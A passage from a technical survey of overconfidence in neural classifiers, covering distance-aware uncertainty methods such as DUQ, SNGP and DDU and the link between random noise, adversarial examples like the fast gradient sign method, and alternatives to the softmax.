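| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
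| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

This comparison separates the two meanings of "far" unusually well. Squaring the features fixes the problem with scale, as expected from the extrapolation argument, but makes little difference on unfamiliar content. The improvement there comes from adding an extra class and examples to train it on. The main drawback is that those examples have to be collected, and they may not resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use.

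### Adding a model of where the data lie

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtain a guarantee with an explicit distance. Beside the classifier, they fit two density models, each a sum of 100 bell curves. One, $q_{\text{in}}$, describes the training data, and the other, $q_{\text{out}}$, describes a broad collection of other images. If $s_y(x)$ is the softmax probability of class *y*, the final probability is

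$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)\,s_y(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The softmax mostly determines the probabilities where the training density $q_{\text{in}}$ is higher, and they approach 1/*K* where $q_{\text{out}}$ is higher, but the predicted class never changes. Training keeps every bell curve in $q_{\text{out}}$ at least twice as wide as the widest in $q_{\text{in}}$, so $q_{\text{out}}$ is always higher far enough from the training data.

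Take the logit gap *f(x)* = 3*x* from the earlier example, and let the densities be single bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 10:

| *x* | Softmax confidence | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.789 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.50002 |

The linear log-odds are still there, but the final confidence no longer depends on them alone.

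Meinke and Hein also prove a limit on the confidence across a region around a point. They took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest region around each in which their network's confidence was provably at most 1.1 times the minimum possible. They then searched these regions for inputs to which other methods give high confidence. With ordinary networks and deep ensembles, every search on all five datasets found an input that received higher confidence than the median normal image. With ACET networks, at most 3.5% of searches succeeded.

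The guarantee contributed little on unfamiliar pictures. When a CIFAR-10 classifier had to flag CIFAR-100 pictures, the AUROC rose from 87.3% for an ordinary network to 94.2% with the guarantee. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated pictures but has no density model, reached 95.3%. Both methods used the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, so the pictures probably account for the gain. Test error on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.3% for an ordinary network to 25.9% with the guarantee. When Tang and colleagues ran a version that used noise instead of the collection, error on CIFAR-100 was 50.7%, about twice that of an ordinary network.

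### When different inputs get the same features

Densities and distances are easier to use in feature space than in pixel space, because features reflect what a picture shows. But Theorem 3.2 uses distance in pixel space, and its guarantee doesn't carry over to feature space if the network maps an unfamiliar input to familiar features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this mapping feature collapse. For example, Pearce and colleagues' network mapped some digits to features like those of ankle boots.

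Feature collapse can follow from learning the task well. Suppose each input has two numbers, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second number, so it gives (1, 1) and (1, 1000) identical features and the same confidence, even though the second number was mostly between −3 and 3 in training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that whether this is a fault depends on what the number represents. For example, a doctor would want to know about an extreme blood value, but not about an extreme temperature on a distant planet.

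Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), revives the RBF output layer. It transforms the features *h* separately for each class and compares the result with a stored centroid $e_c$, a list of *n* numbers:

$$K_c = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores needn't add up to 1, so all of them can be low. With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. DUQ overcame the old training problems by training each score as a separate yes-or-no answer and updating the centroids as moving averages of the training features. Without further constraints, it matched a softmax network's accuracy of 92.4% on Fashion-MNIST.

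To discourage collapse, DUQ also penalizes the network if the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input is either much larger or much smaller than 1. A large gradient makes the output jumpy, and a small one means that the network ignores changes. The table gives AUROCs:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
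| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 86.1% | 93.3% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the softmax with distances made the ranking worse unless the penalty was also added. A distance-based output is therefore not enough by itself, presumably because the network gave many house numbers nearly the same features as CIFAR-10 classes.

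Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty controls the gradient of a single number, so the network can still be insensitive to changes in every direction perpendicular to that gradient. The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%, and with it each pass through the training data took 103 seconds, compared with 21 for a softmax network. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ trained to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only after a different constraint replaced the penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) also removes the penalty and builds limits on sensitivity into the network itself.

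### Preserving distances from layer to layer

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) argues for limiting how much a network can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. The limit on shrinking prevents collapse, and the limit on stretching keeps tiny changes in the input from altering the features greatly.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, obtain them from skip connections. A residual block computes *x* + *g(x)*, where *g* is the learned part. If *g* changes by at most *a* times the distance between two inputs, with *a* below 1, it can cancel only a fraction *a* of that distance or add as much again. After *B* blocks,

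$$(1-a)^B \;\le\; \frac{\text{distance between features}}{\text{distance between inputs}} \;\le\; (1+a)^B$$

With ten blocks and *a* = 0.1, the ratio is between 0.35 and 2.6. With *a* = 0.5, it is between 0.001 and 58, so near-collapse is still possible. To limit *a*, Liu and colleagues use spectral normalization, which scales down a weight matrix whenever it would stretch some vector by more than a chosen factor. They tune this factor, so a trained network doesn't necessarily satisfy the condition.

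A continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features must give some different inputs the same features, so no such network can preserve distances between all possible images. But Liu and colleagues note that distances can be approximately preserved after a large reduction in dimension. This is plausible for realistic images because they occupy a small part of pixel space.

Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), combines this constraint with a Gaussian process in place of the last layer. The variance of the logits is then low near the training examples' features and rises with distance from them. The softmax probabilities, averaged over this variance, become less confident. Liu and colleagues tested each part separately. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking in which higher is better:

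| Network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

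For networks trained on CIFAR-100, replacing the linear last layer and using features that keep unfamiliar pictures apart from familiar ones helped only when done together. SNGP was almost as accurate as an ordinary network and took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for the ensemble.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports a comparison less favourable to SNGP, using AUROC and a different uncertainty score. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, SNGP scored 94.0% and plain softmax entropy 94.4%. In distinguishing CIFAR-100 from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, SNGP scored 78.9% and softmax entropy 81.5%.

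The same paper proposes a simpler method, DDU, which keeps the softmax. DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalization, then measures epistemic uncertainty with a density score like the one Pearce and colleagues used. The softmax output still indicates aleatoric uncertainty. DUQ can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because an ambiguous digit halfway between two centroids looks far from both.

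| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

These AUROCs came without any loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But DDU adds a warning without correcting the softmax confidence, so anyone who reads only that output may still see 0.9999 for an unfamiliar picture.

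In Rashid and colleagues' tests, DDU rejected every input that had been moved 10,000 units or more. Its results on valid images varied with the training data. The share of unfamiliar images it accepted as normal fell from 51.1% to 38.0% for CIFAR-10 but rose from 10.9% to 47.7% for MNIST. Rashid and colleagues used LeNet for MNIST, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* had already reported that the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap in that network, which has no skip connections. The MNIST result is therefore partly due to using DDU with an unsuitable network.

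DUQ and DDU are still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cautions that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the network's architecture and training.

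## Random noise and worst-case changes to an input

Hess and colleagues write that extrapolation makes the softmax "very sensitive to noise", and they use "noise" for adversarial changes as well. But random noise is independent of the network's weights, whereas an attacker chooses a change to match them, so a linear classifier responds very differently to the two.

### Small changes that add up

The standard argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose a two-class linear classifier computes the log-odds $w\cdot x + b$ from *n* input numbers. Adding a change η to the input shifts the log-odds by

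$$w\cdot\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\eta_i$$

Suppose also that no input number may change by more than ε. Each term then contributes at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and it does so when the change has the same sign as the weight. If every sign matches, all the terms push in one direction and the log-odds rise by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where *m* is the average size of a weight. Reversing all the signs lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

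If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the terms mostly cancel. Each term has mean zero and the variances add, so the typical shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When the weights are of similar size, this is about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The aligned change therefore produces a shift about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, whatever the values of $\varepsilon$ and $m$.

Take an image of 784 pixels, with *m* = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that the classifier currently gets right with log-odds of 4:

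| Change to each pixel | Shift in log-odds | New log-odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | right class, confidence 0.98 |
| 0.1 up or down at random | typically 0.28 either way | about 3.7 to 4.3 | right class, confidence 0.98 or 0.99 |
| 0.1 against the sign of its weight | −7.84 | −3.84 | wrong class, confidence 0.98 |

The two changes have the same size in every pixel and the same overall length, 2.8. They differ only in their signs. To change the class, random signs would have to produce a shift more than 14 times the typical one, which happens less than once in 10<sup>44</sup> attempts.

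Linearity therefore predicts that a classifier will be strongly sensitive to aligned changes in its input but only weakly sensitive to small random noise.

Hess and colleagues' own theory concerns aligned changes. They measure robustness by a Lipschitz constant, which gives the sensitivity in the most damaging direction. For the log-odds in this example, the constant is 2.8, the length of the weight vector. Multiplying it by the length of the change gives 7.84, which equals the aligned shift and is 28 times the typical random shift.

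The gap widens with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so √*n* is 388. The gap is smaller when the weights are uneven. If only 100 pixels in the 784-pixel image had nonzero weight, an aligned change would be 10 times as effective as a random one instead of 28 times.

Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier shouldn't respond to changes that small, but that in a linear classifier with enough inputs, many of them can add up to a large shift in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to the one faint signal that matches its weights and not to much stronger ones.

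Random noise can also be so strong that it destroys the picture. In the example, random signs would typically shift the log-odds by 4 only at ε = 1.43, which is more than the whole distance from black to white, so no digit would be left to recognise. A confident answer to such an input is the fault measured in the experiments with pure noise, not sensitivity to a small change.

### The fast gradient sign method

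A deep network has no single weight vector for its pixels, but a ReLU or maxout network is linear within each region of the input space. The gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel, then plays the role of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Compute the cross-entropy loss *J* for the image *x* and its correct label *y*.
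2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, multiply it by ε and add the result to the image.

In symbols,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

For a two-class linear classifier, this is exactly the worst possible change of its size. With ε = 0.25, it raised such a classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. For a deep network it is only an approximation, because a large step can leave the region where the gradient was computed. It worked well anyway:

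| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These results date from 2014. Attacks developed since then take many small steps and find misclassified images much closer to the original. A change of 0.25 per pixel is large, but people can still read the altered digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. On ImageNet, ε = 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified a photograph.

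Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. The network in the table still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but its confidence on those errors was far below the 60.6% it averaged on normal digits, which would let a user reject them. Some of the difference in confidence comes from the output layer, since the highest probability in a ten-class softmax can't be below 10%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every version that resisted the attack failed to fit its training data well.

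Goodfellow et al. (2015) offer two other kinds of evidence that deep networks behave linearly enough for the argument to apply. When they moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the attack direction, the logits changed in visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes ε. They also tested two other classifiers on altered digits that had fooled a maxout network. On the digits that each classifier also got wrong, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. They suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier.

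This would also explain why averaging helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the digits altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those altered to fool just one member.

The explanation is still in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, derives adversarial examples from the same first-order calculation.

### Training on random noise

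If random noise hardly moves the score, training on it should do little against aligned changes. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by training maxout networks on digits with different kinds of added change and attacking each network with the fast gradient sign method:

| Change added during training | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| ε up or down at random in each pixel | 86.2% |
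| A random amount between −ε and ε in each pixel | 90.4% |
| Fast gradient sign changes | 17.9% |

Training on aligned changes, known as adversarial training, cut the errors by four fifths. Training on random changes of the same maximum size made almost no difference. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident when it was wrong, with a mean confidence of 81.4%.

### How much larger random noise has to be

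The factor √*n* also applies to deep networks if their decision boundaries are nearly flat. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose boundaries between pairs of classes curve little enough. If an image is moved in a random direction, the distance to the first error is typically about √*n* times the distance to the nearest error in any direction.

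They also studied a mixture of the two, in which an attacker chooses the worst change within *k* randomly chosen dimensions. The attacker then needs a change $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as the shortest one across all *n* dimensions. With a random 1% of the dimensions, the change is only 10 times as long and may still be invisible in a photograph.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the mixed case on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and between 1% and 100% of the dimensions. On average, the measured distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. For ImageNet pictures, √*n* is about 400. Random noise had to be clearly visible to make a network mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke, whereas the worst change in ten random dimensions was much harder to notice. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) obtained the same √*n* scaling for other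 kinds of random noise.

### What a small error rate in noise implies

A classifier can label most randomly noisy copies of an image correctly and still misclassify an image very close to the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how the error rate under noise relates to the distance to the nearest error. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and assumed that the correct label stays the same.

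Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance *d* from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The noisy image crosses the boundary when this variable exceeds *d*. If that happens with probability μ, then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1, this gives:

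| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

The formula doesn't include the number of input values, *n*, but a typical noisy image lies about σ√*n* from the original. With three input values, this distance is 0.17, less than the 0.23 to the nearest error at a 1% error rate. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is 5.54, so a classifier that gets 99% of such noisy images right would have an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would only about double the distance to the nearest error.

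Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified it 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. For example, under noise with σ = 0.08, a network labeled a photograph of a panda a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class was allowed, the attack found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network labeled an "indri", a kind of lemur.

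They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original input than one should expect from the networks' error rates in random noise. A network can be only weakly sensitive to random noise and still have an error near the input, because in high dimensions even a very low error rate in noise implies one.

One of their results holds for a decision boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, implies that if a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate in noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is greatest when the boundary is flat. The theorem doesn't bound the distance from the original image to an error.

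### Training that helps with both

If the same boundary causes both errors in noise and errors near the input, moving it further from the input should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise each reduced both, though adversarial training moved the nearest error further away and noise training helped more with noise. These results are consistent with the 2014 experiment, in which training on random noise gave almost no protection. The fast gradient sign changes there had a length of about 7, whereas Ford and colleagues searched for errors within a distance of 1. Noise training could increase the distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 0.4 without helping against a change of length 7.

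Neither method makes a network robust to every kind of change. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Some small changes to an input greatly reduce a network's accuracy even though they are neither random nor chosen by an attacker. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on very noisy photographs, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published copies of them, which were stored as JPEG files. The JPEG compression had left traces that people can hardly see.

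MNIST is an exception to the link between robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case changes. An adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small worst-case changes but was less accurate than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%). It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but makes the network far from linear.

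In more recent comparisons, the two kinds of robustness also overlap but are not the same. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures both, reports that adversarial training improves both but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed only at random changes preserve more of that accuracy but protect less against worst-case changes.

### The shape of the boundary

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because a long enough step in any direction that partly matches the gradient produces one. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and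 smoothly from one direction to the next, and it usually stayed small in the directions between them. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

This contradicts an older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. It is also consistent with random noise rarely producing them, because 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available and a random change lies almost entirely outside those 50.

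Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, so a flat boundary is not a weakness in itself. In the linear formula, the distance to the boundary is the log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector, so a linear classifier with small weights can be robust if its log-odds are large enough.

### Current networks in random noise

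Current image networks tolerate a great deal of random noise, though some tolerate far more than others. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained networks on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was between 20% and 44% of the full pixel range. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 76.6% for a large vision transformer and from 78.4% to 30.5% for a tiny one. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this noise has a length of about 80 to 170, thousands of times the distance at which Ford and colleagues' attack made a network classify the panda as an indri. *SwordBench* (2026) shows that CLIP, a network that matches images with text, also tolerates mild noise. Its accuracy began to drop visibly at severity level 3 of 5 for Gaussian noise and level 4 for shot noise.

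Kim and colleagues attribute part of the tolerance to averaging. Averaging *k* pixels divides the noise variance by *k*, so averaging over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by 16. But if an attacker raises every pixel in the patch by ε, the average also rises by ε. The difference between *m*√*n* and *mn* therefore also appears within a single layer.

They recommend larger patches for this reason, but they measure robustness by the change in a network's rank among the 1,174, which can be misleading. In one pair of transformers that differed only in patch size, the one with larger patches rose more places when noise was added but was still less accurate on the noisy inputs, at 58.4% against 62.2%.

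Another cause of sensitivity is how pixels are scaled before the first layer. Networks usually subtract a constant from each pixel and divide by another. CLIP divides by about 0.26, while many other transformers divide by 0.5, so any change to the image, random or aligned, becomes nearly twice as large in CLIP as in those networks. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on pet photographs with 0.5 instead, its accuracy on noisy images rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

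Softmax confidence can react too little to noise. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to MNIST and ImageNet images and found that confidence didn't fall steadily. On MNIST it stayed high even when the digits were badly distorted. Confidence did change when they multiplied the pixel values of an ImageNet picture by a constant, which leaves its content intact. It rose from 0.925 to 0.969 with a factor of 1.3 and fell to 0.879 with a factor of 0.7.

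## Does overconfidence far from the data explain adversarial examples?

Hess and colleagues end their argument by claiming that unjustified confidence far from the training data partly explains adversarial attacks. If so, a classifier that becomes less confident away from its training data should be harder to attack. Several groups have built such classifiers or proved theorems about ideal ones, and their results seem at first to support the claim.

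### Cones and centroids

Hess and colleagues' own argument is geometric. Adding the same vector *v* to every class's weight vector adds the same number, $v\cdot h$, to every logit, so it changes no probability. If there are *K* classes and at least *K* − 1 features, one can normally choose *v* so that the new vectors, $Z_k = w_k + v$, all have the same length. The squared distance from the features *h* to such a vector is

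$$\lVert h-Z_k\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot Z_k + \lVert Z_k\rVert^2$$

The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the class with the largest logit is always the one with the nearest centroid $Z_k$ (their Theorem 1).

Suppose two classes have the weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to both gives the centroids (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are equally long. Features of (1, 2) produce logits of 3 and 2, so the classifier chooses class 1 with a confidence of 0.73. The centroid of class 1 is also the nearer of the two, at a distance of 1.4. Features of (10, 20) lie in the same direction but are 20.6 from that centroid, and the confidence rises to 0.99995.

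Each class therefore occupies a cone in feature space, and the prediction depends only on which cone contains the features. Hess and colleagues suggest that images vulnerable to one-pixel attacks probably lie far from their centroid, where a small change can move them into another cone while the softmax is still too confident.

Their Theorem 2 is meant to support this. If a change Δ to the input moves the prediction from class *k* to class *l*, and the features move from *h* to $\tilde h$, then

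$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \frac{\lVert Z_l-Z_k\rVert-\lVert\tilde h-Z_l\rVert-\lVert h-Z_k\rVert}{L_p}$$

where $L_p$ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features. With centroids at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), features that move from (4, 0) to (−4, 0), and $L_p$ = 2, the change must have a length of at least 4.

The theorem guarantees robustness near the centroids, but it doesn't show that distant features are easy to attack. Features at (20, 0) lie 15 from their centroid, so the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. But the boundary between the two classes is the vertical axis, 20 away, so an attacker would need a change of length 10 or more. Features at the centroid are only 5 from the boundary, so the guaranteed minimum there is only 2.5. Moving outwards along a centroid's direction makes an image harder to attack, although it also raises the confidence.

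For *K* classes, centroids of equal length are farthest apart when the cosine of the angle between each pair is −1/(*K* − 1), the even spacing that Pearce and colleagues observed in trained networks. Hess and colleagues also write that such centroids are farthest apart at right angles. This is true when no centroid has a negative entry, as when centroids are averages of ReLU features, but not in general. Centroids of length 1 are 1.41 apart at right angles, and even spacing increases this only to 1.49 with ten classes, but to 2 with two classes.

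### The Gauss network

Hess and colleagues used such averages in their replacement for the softmax, the Gauss network. It has one centroid $C_k$ per class, the mean of that class's training features, and its confidence falls with distance from the centroid:

$$\kappa_k = \exp\!\big(-\lVert h-C_k\rVert^2\big)$$

The confidence is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at 1 and 0.0001 at 3. As with DUQ's scores, all the values can be low at once. After ordinary training, Hess and colleagues trained the hidden layers further to pull each image's features towards its class's centroid. They then ran one-pixel attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with three runs for each kind of network:

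| Network | Accuracy | Successful attacks | Mean confidence after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, softmax | 92.5–93.0% | 44–52% | 0.79–0.84 |
| VGG16, Gauss | 92.7–93.1% | 13–18% | 0.59–0.70 |
| ResNet18, softmax | 94.4–95.0% | 33–34% | 0.76–0.79 |
| ResNet18, Gauss | 94.2–94.8% | 5–7% | 0.49–0.63 |

The Gauss network also gave noise images a confidence close to zero, while ordinary networks generally gave them more than 0.9. It therefore reduced both faults, with almost no loss of accuracy.

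The drop in successful attacks is too large to be chance, even with 500 images, but it's unclear what caused it. The Gauss network has a different output, different centroids and retrained features. By Theorem 1, choosing the nearest $Z_k$ gives the same predictions as the softmax, so replacing one with the other couldn't by itself prevent any misclassifications. The improvement must come from the new centroids, the retrained features or a rejection rule. Hess and colleagues treat any image with a Gauss confidence below 0.1 as an outlier, and their discussion suggests that they didn't count attacks that ended below this threshold. The same rule would never reject an image with a ten-class softmax, whose confidence can't be below 0.1. Testing a softmax on the retrained features and the Gauss confidence on the original ones would have separated these effects, but they did neither.

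A one-pixel attack is also a weak test, because an attacker who can change every pixel slightly has many more options. Hess and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method, which changes all the pixels in one step, on MNIST. The Gauss network's accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's as the step size grew. But its confidence in its errors rose to about 0.56, its average confidence on normal digits, so with large enough changes, low confidence no longer distinguished attacked images from normal ones.

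### A softmax with flatter tails

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, changed less. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they used the softmax or its replacement. Their derivation begins with a way to obtain the ordinary softmax. Give each class a bell curve in the space of logits, centred on the vector $e_k$ that has a 1 for that class and 0 everywhere else. The probability that a logit vector *z* came from each class is then exactly its softmax probability. Bell curves fall off so fast that, far out, even a small difference in distance makes one class overwhelmingly more likely. Wang and Loog substitute a curve that falls off as the inverse square of the distance, which gives soft-Rmax:

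$$p_i = \frac{\lVert z-e_i\rVert^{-2}}{\sum_k \lVert z-e_k\rVert^{-2}}$$

Far from the origin, *z* is almost equally distant from every $e_k$, so all the probabilities approach 1/*K*. With two classes:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Soft-Rmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 3, 0 | 0.953 | 0.714 |
| 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.555 |
| 100, 0 | 1 (rounded) | 0.505 |

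Soft-Rmax removes the overconfidence shown in Gal and Ghahramani's drawing. When Wang and Loog attacked MNIST images with an extremely large step of 100 per pixel, the softmax network misclassified all of them with a confidence of 1, while the soft-Rmax network's confidence stayed near that of a random guess.

Soft-Rmax also helped against smaller changes. The table gives accuracy in percent, softmax first, against an attack of ten small steps with a total of at most ε per input value:

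| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.8 / 97.8 | 80.3 / 80.3 | 61.4 / 61.0 |
| ε = 0.1 | 53.5 / 69.7 | 10.4 / 44.3 | 1.9 / 9.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.02 / 33.9 | 4.8 / 18.1 | 0.05 / 2.2 |

Wang and Loog give two reasons. The first is the flat tail. A gradient attack changes the image in whatever direction raises the loss. With a softmax, that direction leads towards another class, but with soft-Rmax the loss also rises when the logits move outwards from (2, 0) to (10, 0). Some attacks therefore fail because they move the logits outwards, where the predicted class stays correct.

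This makes the classifier harder to attack by that method without removing the adversarial examples. Wang and Loog tested a crude attack that uses no gradients and shifts a digit from the average image of its class towards the average image of another. For eight of the ten digits, this attack reduced the soft-Rmax network's accuracy more than a gradient attack with full access to the network did. Against the softmax network, the gradient attack was always more damaging. They take this as evidence that the tail contributes to robustness, but it also means that testing with gradient attacks makes soft-Rmax look more robust than it is.

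Their second reason probably matters more for the adversarial examples that remain. A softmax network can lower its loss by enlarging its weights, which makes the probability change more steeply at the boundary but doesn't move the boundary. Soft-Rmax has finite targets, so enlarging the weights soon stops helping and training has to widen the margin between the boundary and the data. Even under the crude attack, the soft-Rmax network remained more accurate than the softmax network on every digit. But the margin is a property of the boundary near the data, and it could widen without any change in the tails.

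### An ideal classifier without adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, connect the two faults by proof. They consider a continuous two-class model that averages over many networks, as in Gal's earlier work, and require two things of it:

1. It gives every training example the correct label with probability 1, and also every variation of an example that leaves its label unchanged, such as a shifted digit.
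2. Around each of these points there is a small ball within which the model stays confident, and outside all the balls its epistemic uncertainty is high.

The model is never confidently wrong, because it gives any input inside a ball the same confident and correct label as the point at the centre, and gives any input outside every ball a probability between, say, 0.1 and 0.9.

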